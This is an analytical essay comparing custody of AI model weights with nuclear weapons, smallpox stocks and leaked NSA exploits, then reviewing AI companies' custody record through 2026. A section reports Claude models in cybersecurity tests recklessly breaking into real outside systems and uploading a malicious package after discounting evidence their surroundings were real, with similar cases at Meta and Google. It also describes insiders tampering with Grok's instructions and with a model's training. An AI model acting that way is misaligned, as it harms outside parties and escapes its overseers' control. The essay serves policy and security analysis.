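A nuclear weapon should always work when the proper authority orders its use, and never work otherwise. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studies nuclear command, calls these the "always" and "never" requirements. A weapon that fails "always" is useless when its owner needs it, much like a model during a lock-out. If it fails "never", a thief or a mutinous officer can use it, as can happen when a model is leaked or captured.

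The two requirements call for opposite arrangements. To survive a surprise attack, a country spreads its weapons over many bases, moves them around and lets some local commanders fire if the attack destroys headquarters. To keep thieves and rebels out, it stores the weapons in a few guarded places, leaves them there and keeps the codes under central control. Tertrais thinks governments have tended to err on the side of keeping weapons ready to use. In the 1950s, for example, American air defence commanders could use nuclear weapons in combat without the president's specific approval.

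In 1960 a committee of the US Congress found that a single 18-year-old sentry with a carbine was protecting American nuclear weapons in Europe from theft and unauthorised use. The discovery led to permissive action links, which are coded locks inside the weapons. The weapon cannot arm without the right code, so a soldier can have custody of a bomb without being able to set it off. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong guesses. The locks ease the conflict between spreading weapons widely and controlling their use, because the government can keep the codes to itself.

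The armed forces were slow to adopt secure locks for nuclear weapons. In the early 1980s about half the American weapons in Europe still had four-digit combination locks, and until 1977 the US Strategic Air Command reportedly used missile launch procedures that bypassed the codes. British crews armed one type of nuclear bomb, in service until 1998, with a bicycle lock key. Pauly and Sagan add that someone who has the weapon and enough time can get past even the best lock.

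Encryption gives stored weights similar protection, though not while a model is running.

### A French device during a coup

On the night of 21 April 1961, four French generals began to seize Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. At Reggan, far to the south in the Sahara, soldiers and civilian engineers were preparing France's fourth nuclear test.

General Jean Thiry, who commanded the test, took his orders from Paris, but the base depended on Algiers for supplies. According to Tertrais, who wrote the book's chapter on France, the leader of the coup, Maurice Challe, telephoned Thiry and asked him not to explode the device, saying "keep it for us, it will always be useful". Paris ordered Thiry to test on or after 24 April. Thiry, who knew Challe well, gave him a vague answer and waited.

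Some soldiers at the base sympathised with the rebels. The head of the technical team feared that the generals would use the device as a bargaining chip, and he urged Thiry to go ahead. A heavily guarded convoy left for the test tower with nothing on board, and an engineer drove the core there in a Citroën 2CV. The team set off the device at dawn on 25 April despite sandy winds that would normally have delayed the test. It produced roughly one kiloton, although the engineers had expected 6 to 18. The coup had collapsed about four hours earlier, but nobody at Reggan knew.

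Tertrais thinks the device was never in serious danger. The generals did not try to send troops for it, and they could not have used it as a bomb, because the machinery that put it together was in the test tower. He concludes that de Gaulle brought the test forward mainly to show he was still in charge. Another specialist, Brian Jenkins, had earlier dismissed the whole story as a myth after talking to former French officials.

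The machinery in the tower was an obstacle, but Pauly and Sagan point out that nobody knows whether the French put it there for safety or for convenience. They also stress that the outcome depended on Thiry, who seriously considered Challe's request. Gregory Giles, who draws lessons from all four crises, finds no sign that the French government had a plan to keep the device from the rebels, and thinks France kept control through luck. That seems fair, since the coup lasted only a few days and two of its leaders had always opposed the nuclear programme and showed little interest in the bomb.

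### Factions in China's nuclear programme

In China, the country's own leader disrupted the nuclear weapons programme. In 1966 Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution and encouraged young radicals, the Red Guards, to attack officials he distrusted. By September the engineers at the 221 Factory in Qinghai, which was central to the programme, had split into rival factions.

In October the army's new missile force fired a missile with a live 12-kiloton warhead across China. It flew over inhabited areas and exploded as planned in the western region of Xinjiang. Nie Rongzhen, who ran the nuclear programme, later wrote that an early explosion or a miss would have had consequences "too ghastly to contemplate". Mark Stokes writes in his chapter on China that the test looked unauthorised to some people. But Nie called it an "assignment", which suggests at least some senior leaders knew about it.

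Early in 1967 a radical group led by Mao's nephew tried to occupy nuclear facilities, and Nie had to order others to stop it. The regional commander in Xinjiang threatened to seize the nuclear test base unless Mao restrained the Red Guards. In Qinghai, a faction from the factory helped occupy a newspaper building, and soldiers killed 169 civilians when they took it back. Premier Zhou Enlai then put the army in charge of the factory. Three months later the programme was stable enough to test China's first hydrogen bomb.

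A separate organisation, 22 Base, already looked after the warheads, so the missile force had no control over them in peacetime. After the unrest, 22 Base moved its main store to tunnels in the Qinling mountains, and in 2013 China still kept most of its warheads there, separately from its missiles. Stokes thinks the Cultural Revolution helped produce this cautious system. He also allows for other reasons, since China had feared a Soviet attack and surveyors had considered the site as early as 1958.

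China put preventing accidental or unauthorized use of its nuclear weapons ahead of ensuring they could always be used, and accepted a greater risk that an enemy could destroy them in one strike. But storing warheads separately from missiles would have done little to restrain Mao himself. China avoided disaster partly because a missile worked and partly because Nie and Zhou had enough authority to calm a crisis that Mao had started.

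### The Soviet collapse

The Soviet Union lost some control over its nuclear weapons in several ways within about three years. In January 1990, during an uprising in Azerbaijan, the air force sent bombers to an airfield near Baku to take nuclear weapons to Russia. Nikolai Sokov, who wrote the Soviet chapter, relies on an anonymous participant for what happened next. A crowd blocked the runway, and the crews heard that armed men were coming in trucks. One bomber fired its cannon into the concrete, moving the shots closer to the crowd until people ran. The aircraft then took off.

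The government learned from this and began withdrawing its shorter-range nuclear weapons from most of the republics outside Russia. But the withdrawals were hasty. Some storage sites received more warheads than they could safely hold, and record-keeping was poor. In 1997 Alexander Lebed, who had briefly run Russia's Security Council the year before, claimed that dozens of portable weapons were missing. The head of an investigation that Lebed had set up did not announce until 2004 that it had matched the records to the weapons.

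The August 1991 coup was a capture, in which plotters including the defence minister and the head of the KGB cut off Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev's telephones at his holiday home in Crimea. They also took his Cheget, the portable console he could use to authorise a nuclear launch, and he did not regain control of it for about 73 hours. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff each had a console too, and these gained the powers of Gorbachev's console when it went out of contact. One of the two men raised the alert level. At an air base in the Far East, crews loaded nuclear weapons onto aircraft and received envelopes containing the arming codes.

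The backup consoles were meant to satisfy the "always" requirement by letting the country retaliate even if an enemy killed its president. They also let anyone who isolated the president take his place, which Sokov thinks required only three people to collude. It is less clear how much the plotters could have done with the weapons. Tertrais reports that the commanders of the strategic forces decided to cut the plotters off from the command system, but Sokov thinks the plotters could have bypassed those commanders. The plotters may also have been unable to order a launch unless the early warning system showed an attack. Control returned to Gorbachev because the coup failed politically, not because a nuclear safeguard stopped it.

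When the Soviet Union broke up that December, four of the new states had nuclear weapons on their territory. In Ukraine, bomber and missile crews began swearing loyalty to the new government, followed by the staff of two weapons stores. Ukraine then physically held some of the weapons but lacked the codes to arm them. Russian experts thought Ukraine could take over operational control within nine months, though Ukrainian specialists advised against doing so because maintaining an arsenal would cost too much. By 1996 all the weapons were in Russia. Planned safeguards worked better here than in the coup, because the locks gave diplomats time. But it also helped the diplomats that the United States had money to offer and few rivals, which may not be the case again.

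In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, who worked at a nuclear plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, began stealing highly enriched uranium because inflation had destroyed the value of his salary. He took 50 to 70 grams at a time, which kept the losses within the plant's allowance for waste. After five months he had about 1.5 kilograms in a jar on his balcony. Nobody at the plant had noticed, and the police found the uranium only because he was with some friends when officers arrested them on other charges.

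### How Pakistan's designs got out

Pakistan went through several changes of government without any publicly known loss of control over its nuclear weapons. In August 1988 a plane crash killed much of the military leadership and President Zia-ul-Haq, who had run the nuclear programme personally. The constitution made the chairman of the Senate acting president, and the chairman happened to be Ghulam Ishaq Khan, a civil servant who had helped to coordinate the programme since the 1970s. When he had to resign in 1993, he gave the programme's secret files to the army.

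Feroz Hassan Khan, who wrote the Pakistani chapter, concludes that the country was never in danger of losing its weapons. He served in the organisation that manages them, so he is well informed but hardly neutral. His reassuring conclusion also depends on the chapter's focus on the weapons themselves, because Pakistan did lose control of designs and equipment for making them.

The leak came from A. Q. Khan, the scientist who built up Pakistan's uranium enrichment. In 1976 Prime Minister Zulfiqar Ali Bhutto gave him his own project, plenty of money and freedom from outside interference, so that he could quickly get what the country needed. Khan later used his network of foreign suppliers to sell nuclear technology abroad. According to Tertrais, the network copied three Pakistani warhead designs. One went to Libya, and the network turned the two more advanced ones into digital files, which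 may have reached other countries or groups.

Feroz Khan blames divided authority in the 1990s, when no single office supervised the scientists. Giles objects that Iran told international inspectors its dealings with the network began in 1987, when one man, Zia, was both president and army chief. A. Q. Khan said army leaders knew what he was doing, but the head of Pakistan's nuclear secretariat denied it. If they did know, part of this was a sale by the custodian. Pakistan has since brought its scientists under central control and created a nuclear security force of about 20,000, but these measures could not recover the designs.

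No safeguard prevented the leak. The damage was limited because Libya still needed nuclear material to build a bomb, and it gave up its programme in 2003 before it had produced any. A stolen model also needs chips to run, but these are much easier to get than weapons-grade uranium because anyone can rent them by the hour.

### Would more nuclear states be safer?

These crises bear on an old dispute about the spread of nuclear weapons, which resembles the argument over rival AI companies. In a 1981 paper, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz suggested that more nuclear states might make the world safer, provided the weapons spread gradually. Knopf (2002) explains the reasoning in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*. A nuclear war would do such huge and obvious damage that leaders will avoid anything that might start one, including a large conventional attack on a nuclear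 state. Deterrence is also easy to achieve, because a country can hide or move a few weapons so that no attacker can be certain of destroying them all.

Sagan replied in 1994 that organisations don't always do what their leaders intend. Military officers may favour attacking a rival before its arsenal is ready and neglect dull work such as protecting weapons from accidents. Both sides agree that deterrence is stable only if nobody attacks while a new arsenal is being built, enough weapons would survive a first strike, and nobody uses one by accident or without authority. They disagree about how reliably new nuclear states will meet those conditions.

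Feaver, a longtime pessimist, checked the four histories against both sets of predictions. Optimists can point out that the command systems were strained but did not collapse, and that China became more cautious after its crisis. Pessimists can point to hurried improvisation, confused lines of command and the importance of individual loyalty. Feaver thinks the Soviet case fits the pessimists' predictions better, but he admits that the histories do not settle the argument.

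Knopf objects to treating the debate as a contest that one theory has to win. A theory can be right most of the time and still be a bad guide to policy. If Waltz's prediction held for nine new nuclear states and the tenth fought a nuclear war, his advice would have been terrible even though his theory was right in nine cases out of ten. Nuclear weapons can also prevent some wars while making accidents more likely, so a government has to weigh one effect against the other. Knopf thinks the debate should also include the economic, environmental and political drawbacks of an arsenal.

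The same trade-off applies to AI companies, but Sagan's argument fits them better than Waltz's. Companies that hold models can be careless or divided, much as armies can. Waltz's argument relies on deterrence, which requires the victim to know who attacked and to be able to strike back. The victim of a cyberattack may not know which company's model helped the attackers, or whether any model did. A rival company with its own model can still help people defend themselves, but this is a different benefit from deterrence.

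### Two authorised stocks of smallpox

Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. The last natural case was in 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. In the mid-1970s more than 70 laboratories held samples of the virus. WHO persuaded nearly all of them to destroy their stocks or hand them over, and since 1984 it has authorised only two repositories, initially at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and at a laboratory in Moscow. In 1994 Russia moved the Moscow stock to Vector, a former Soviet biological weapons laboratory in Siberia. The Atlanta repository remains in place.

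Smallpox is kept in two laboratories more for political reasons than because of reliability theory. A single store would have been easier to guard, but during the Cold War neither superpower would have left the only supply with the other. Both laboratories had also worked with WHO on the eradication campaign. WHO inspectors visit each laboratory about every two years.

A smallpox death in 1978 strengthened the case for having few holders. Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. She caught smallpox and died that September. Her mother caught it too but survived, and the head of the laboratory, Henry Bedson, killed himself. An official inquiry thought the virus had probably travelled through a duct, but a court cleared the university of breaking safety law, and nobody has established how Parker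 was infected. WHO had already refused to make Birmingham one of its permanent smallpox centres, and the laboratory was trying to finish its work before it closed at the end of the year. Reducing the number of holders was the right policy, but it may have rushed the Birmingham researchers.

Closing smallpox laboratories left some samples unaccounted for. In July 2014, a government scientist clearing out a cold room near Washington found six vials of smallpox from the 1950s, two of which still contained live virus. Official statements that only two places had the virus had been wrong for about thirty years, and inspecting those two places could not have revealed the error.

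A custodian can also cheat. The Soviet Union was an authorised holder of smallpox when, according to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of its biological weapons programme, it was producing the virus by the ton for use in war. Inspecting the official freezer would not have uncovered a factory somewhere else. Outside evaluators at an AI company would likewise miss a second copy of a model if the company kept it on machines the evaluators didn't know about.

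WHO's position is that the two countries should eventually destroy their stocks. In 2011 its member states reaffirmed that this should happen once essential research on tests, vaccines and drugs is complete, but they set no date, and discussions in 2014 and 2019 did not produce one. Meanwhile, guarding the stocks is becoming less important, because it won't stop someone who can make the virus. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail, for around $100,000.

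### The American exploits that fed WannaCry and NotPetya

An exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to break into a computer. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, collects exploits and keeps some of them secret. One of these, EternalBlue, used a flaw in Microsoft Windows that let an attacker take over a computer without its user clicking on anything. The *Washington Post* reported that the agency used EternalBlue for more than five years, so Microsoft's customers went without a fix for that long.

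In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish the NSA's hacking tools. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed the Windows flaw that one of these tools, EternalBlue, exploited, apparently after a warning from the agency. The group published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, which locked people's files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and English hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

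The British researcher Marcus Hutchins stopped the outbreak by registering an unused web address he had found in the program. He did it to track the infections and did not know the address worked as an off switch.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. According to the American and British governments, hackers from Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread using two NSA exploits, one of them EternalBlue, and a tool that stole passwords, so it could move from an unpatched computer to patched ones on the same network. A White House estimate put the damage at $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk kept copies of the data controlling its network on about 150 servers, and NotPetya wiped nearly all of them at once, a common-cause failure. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that one server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline.

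The public still doesn't know how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. Two people who worked for the NSA had taken large amounts of secret material home, but prosecutors never charged either of them with passing it to the group. The agency may also have exposed some of its tools by using them. The security company Symantec found in 2019 that Chinese hackers had used versions of them since March 2016, five months before the first leak, perhaps after studying an American attack. A hosted AI model has a similar weakness, because a competitor can buy the model's answers and train its own model on them.

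Once the NSA knew its exploit had been stolen, it could tell Microsoft, and a patch could make the exploit useless on any computer that installed it. Most of WannaCry's victims had still not installed the patch two months after its release. A company whose model weights are stolen lacks the NSA's advantage, because no single patch can protect people from everything the model can do.

### What carries over to weights

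Weights have something in common with each of these things, but the closest comparisons are with information, such as exploits and warhead designs.

| What the custodian holds | Can a thief copy it and leave the original? | What does the thief still need? | How could others get it without stealing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon | No | A way past the lock | A national weapons programme |
| A warhead design | Yes | Nuclear material and a factory | Years of expert work |
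| Smallpox virus | Yes, by growing a small sample | A laboratory and skilled staff | Building it from DNA |
| A software exploit | Yes | Computers without the patch | Finding the same flaw |
| Model weights | Yes | Chips, which can be rented | Training a similar model or downloading one later |

Guards can discover the theft of a warhead by counting those that remain, but only if they do the count. In August 2007 an American bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear missiles on board by mistake. Copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so the company has to detect the act of copying. A patient thief could take small amounts at a time, as Smirnov did, so that the copying looks like normal traffic.

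Model weights are also harder to lock away. Governments can leave nuclear weapons in a bunker for years, and smallpox research needs only two laboratories. AI companies earn money by running their models all day, and their engineers need access to improve them. The weights must therefore be available to authorized users every minute (the "always" requirement), which makes it much harder to prevent unauthorized use (the "never" requirement) than it is with a stored bomb.

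Models also improve every year, so a stolen copy soon loses its value. But this means an AI company has to protect a more valuable model each year, with security it may have designed for a weaker one, whereas China could build one set of tunnels and use them for decades.

The lessons about people are probably the ones that apply best to AI. Thiry had to decide whose orders to follow, and the Soviet plotters needed only a few people in the right jobs. A. Q. Khan could sell designs because his superiors had given him freedom so that he could work fast. AI companies also depend on staff whose loyalties may divide in a crisis, and on researchers who dislike security that slows them down.

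But the histories are limited as evidence. In his preface, Sokolski warns that it is "unclear just what these stories teach" and that they shouldn't be read as a list of policies. Each crisis involved different technology and different people, some of whom had reasons to lie about what they had intended. His co-editor also chose countries that had been through coups or revolutions, so the four cases probably overstate how often custody is strained in this way. On the other hand, nobody can study a close call that a government has kept secret or a theft that nobody noticed.

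No nuclear weapon is known to have been stolen, but this is limited evidence that the risk of theft is low. Ten countries, including Israel, have held nuclear weapons for a combined total of a little over 500 years. If each had run an independent 0.3% risk of theft a year, there would still have been about a 22% chance of no thefts in 500 years. The record makes a yearly risk of 1% look unlikely, but it can't rule out 0.3%, and five custodians with that risk would have about a 14% chance of at least one theft in ten years. A similar record for AI companies would be even weaker evidence, because a company may never find out that somebody has copied its model's weights.

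## How reliable AI companies have been as custodians

The AI companies' record covers only about four years, but it includes a boardroom crisis, a dispute with a government, models that broke into other organisations' computers, and leaked weights.

### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI was controlled by a charity, whose board oversaw several for-profit companies that raised money and employed the staff. The board owed its legal duty to the charity's purpose. Typically only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce such a duty, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. Investors had agreed to a cap on their profits. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in 2023 but had no seat on the board.

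OpenAI's board had six members. Chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever ran the company, and the other three were outsiders. Any four members could dismiss Altman without asking investors or staff, and on Friday 17 November 2023 Sutskever and the outsiders did so. They told Altman on a video call and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

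Investors and senior staff spent the weekend trying to get Altman back. On Sunday night the board refused and appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take the Microsoft jobs unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. The staff also had money at stake, because outside investors who had been about to buy some of their shares were withdrawing.

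Late on Tuesday the board gave in. Altman returned as chief executive, though not yet as a director, and three of the four people who had voted against him left the board. The directors still had the formal power to keep Altman out, but if they had used it, only a few dozen employees would have stayed.

The board's weakness is part of the explanation. INSEAD Knowledge's *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call* points out that the board had not replaced three members who had left, that too few of its members had the corporate experience to deal with Microsoft, and that the founders who sat on it had fallen out with one another. On this account, the founders had set the board up to fail. A larger and more experienced board might have prepared its case, warned Microsoft and explained itself to the staff, but it would still have needed the staff to stay.

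### What the trial added

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued it in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit mission. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and several people central to the crisis testified.

Sutskever had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The Israeli business site CTech reported that he had written a 52-page document setting out his concerns, at the board's request, and had discussed removing Altman with Murati. Murati said in recorded testimony that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Former directors said he resisted their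 oversight. Altman replied that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

So the dismissal was less impulsive than it looked in 2023. But the directors had not persuaded the people whose support they needed. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called the firing "amateur city" and testified that he never got a clear explanation of what Altman was supposed to have hidden, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

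More important for custody, Sutskever had said in a deposition before the trial that the board discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic in the days after Altman's dismissal. Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. The talks failed, but two of the companies that now hold the strongest models could have merged over a weekend, with no regulator involved.

Control of OpenAI had been in dispute long before 2023. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported Altman's testimony that Musk had once pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with his car company, Tesla, and had wanted that control to pass to his children when he died. Altman was a defendant with reason to make Musk look bad, and Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. If Altman's account is accurate, Musk's family could have inherited control of one of the leading custodians.

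On 18 May, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, according to Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The jury therefore did not have to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. In October 2025, OpenAI had reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a social purpose against profit. The non-profit kept the right to appoint the corporation's directors and about a quarter of the shares.

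### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way companies with a social purpose lose it over time. Their example is a company with many small shareholders and a policy of not polluting. A bidder offers a high price for the shares and plans to raise profits by polluting. Each shareholder may dislike the plan but feels free to sell, because their few shares will not decide the outcome. The directors can anticipate such a bid and start polluting first, so that no bidder can offer more.

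The usual remedy for profit pressure is to take power away from shareholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did. OpenAI put a charity in charge, and Anthropic gave a trust the right to elect most of its directors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that both companies guarded against the wrong people. An AI company depends on scarce researchers and enormous computing power, and because a young company has little cash, it pays for both partly in shares. The chapter calls these people and firms "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as any shareholder does, and they can also bring the company to a halt by leaving.

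OpenAI employees who had forced Altman's return saw the value of their shares nearly triple in a year, as a share sale that closed in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion. They also had less reason than most workers to fear that a risky strategy would cost them their jobs, because they could find new ones within days. Although the board could dismiss a chief executive, it could not replace the staff or the servers that Microsoft supplied. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" without those servers.

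One proposed remedy is to give staff more shares if the company meets safety targets. But someone would have to measure safety, and shares that pay out after three years would not reflect a danger that takes ten years to appear. Companies could instead borrow on terms that penalise them for dropping their mission, and use the money to pay cash to people who would otherwise get shares, but few lenders want to make such loans. The chapter concludes that citizens who think AI is a serious threat should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

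The chapter describes its account of November 2023 as partly speculation. Employees might have revolted out of loyalty to Altman or because the board would not tell them what he had done, and either reason could have led someone with no shares to sign the letter.

Events in 2026 also count against the idea that drift is inevitable. Anthropic has superstakeholders too, including Google and Amazon, yet it refused a demand from the Pentagon at a cost it estimates in the billions of dollars. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers compete with it. Staff can evidently use their leverage for a cause as well as for money. Those who supply a custodian's labour and chips have a veto, whatever the company's charter says, and nobody can be sure in advance how they will use it.

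### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to do many things that ordinary customers can't, including some offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), ordered that all the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

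The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new wording. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, to declare Anthropic essential and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

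Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, that order would have covered Google and Amazon, which work for the military and supply much of Anthropic's computing power. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March under two laws, which is why two courts reached opposite results.

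On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on nearly every point. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair hearing. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. By the end, government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

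On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law behind it has a broader definition, which the majority read to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They accepted that the Pentagon could check the model it already had, but the Pentagon would also need new versions, and Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each one in training.

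Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deceptive sabotage and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's terms and becoming a national security threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings of this kind since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The government could also appeal against Lin's decision, so the law may stay unsettled for years.

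### Coercion or prudence

One reading of the dispute is that a state tried to coerce a custodian. The two threats of 24 February contradict each other, since one implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to use and the other that it was too important to lose. Officials also did not act as if they believed that Anthropic might sabotage its software. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, the official who had written the case for it emailed Amodei about the contract and said "we are very close here". By April, White House officials were discussing how the government could use Mythos.

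On the other reading, a state declined to depend on a supplier that could withhold something vital. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts from the majority opinion that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin discusses one such episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but officials wondered what would happen if it objected next time. The majority called the prospect of a model shutting down during an operation "deeply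 sobering", according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026).

These readings fit different parts of what the government did. Lin herself wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and a general who worries about the next version of Claude has a fair reason to choose one. But that worry does not explain why the housing finance regulator also had to stop using Claude, or why a company that makes army boots could not buy it for its accounts department. Coercion is the better explanation for those measures.

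The episode complicates the case for rival holders. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The competition that protects customers when a custodian fails also lets a government get around a custodian that refuses. Anthropic's refusal hurt the company badly and probably changed little about what the military can do with AI. It would have mattered far more if Anthropic had been the only holder, but the government would then have had much more reason to use the Defense Production Act.

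The Pentagon had copies of the model that Anthropic could not alter or monitor, but it still felt exposed because it would need the next version. Almost every other customer has less independence, so anyone who depends on a hosted model has reason to share that concern.

### Models that broke out of tests

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which it lost control of Claude models during cybersecurity tests and they broke into real outside systems. It published its own account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, in September. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the test machines connected to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where programmers could have downloaded it.

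Anthropic put only part of the blame on the configuration. It also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal anything. These findings cover only the four cases, and UK government testers reported a separate case.

No weights left Anthropic and nobody stole anything from it, but the incidents count as leaks of the milder kind, even though no human intended them. Vetting customers does not protect against such incidents, because the testers were authorised users doing safety work. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar break-in by one of its models, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. Developers that test in similar ways can make the same mistake, and each extra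 developer adds test machines that somebody has to set up correctly.

Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the cases. But the public count of such cases depends heavily on how willing each company is to search its own logs and report what it finds.

### Weights that got out, and insiders who meddled

The best-documented leak of model weights followed Meta's release of LLaMA in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted the files on the message board 4chan, where anyone could download them. Meta had by then sent copies to many people outside the company, so the leak was more a failure of vetted access than of the company's own security. Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. An unfamiliar model appeared online, and the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Neither model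 was the strongest of its day, and Meta released LLaMA's successor openly within five months of the leak.

Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading AI company's best weights, but thieves have taken other information. According to the *New York Times*, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details of discussions about the company's technology, and OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI. According to the indictment, he pasted the material into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a private account over roughly a year. Google did not discover those uploads until the end of 2023. As with Smirnov's thefts of uranium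 in Podolsk, each step was small enough to look like ordinary work.

Other accusations are weaker evidence. Musk's xAI claimed that a former engineer had stolen its secrets for OpenAI, but a judge dismissed the suit because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced him to do so, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The Justice Department has charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco, and his lawyers have asked the public to withhold judgment. Neither case is about model weights, but the second, if proven, would show how close a hostile insider can get to the people who decide what happens to the weights.

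Insiders have also altered models. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for deliberately interfering with the training of one of its models, and later sued him for about a million dollars. In February 2025 someone changed the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot, Grok, so that it would ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI said that an employee had done this without permission. In May Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, and xAI again blamed an unauthorised change, made by someone who had got round its review process.

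Of the publicly known incidents, the Grok episodes come closest to capture, because someone inside a custodian altered a model to serve a private purpose. The changes were crude, and users noticed within hours or days because the answers were public and absurd. A subtler change to a model that only a few officials use would have no public users to notice it.

### How little the record fixes

Supporters and critics of custody both appeal to this history. Estimating the failure rate it implies requires a definition of failure and a count of the time during which failures could have happened. Five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) over the four years since ChatGPT appeared make 20 company-years, which is a slight overestimate because xAI is younger. If failure means a leadership crisis in which a company's board and management fight openly for control and its survival is in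 doubt, there has been one, at OpenAI.

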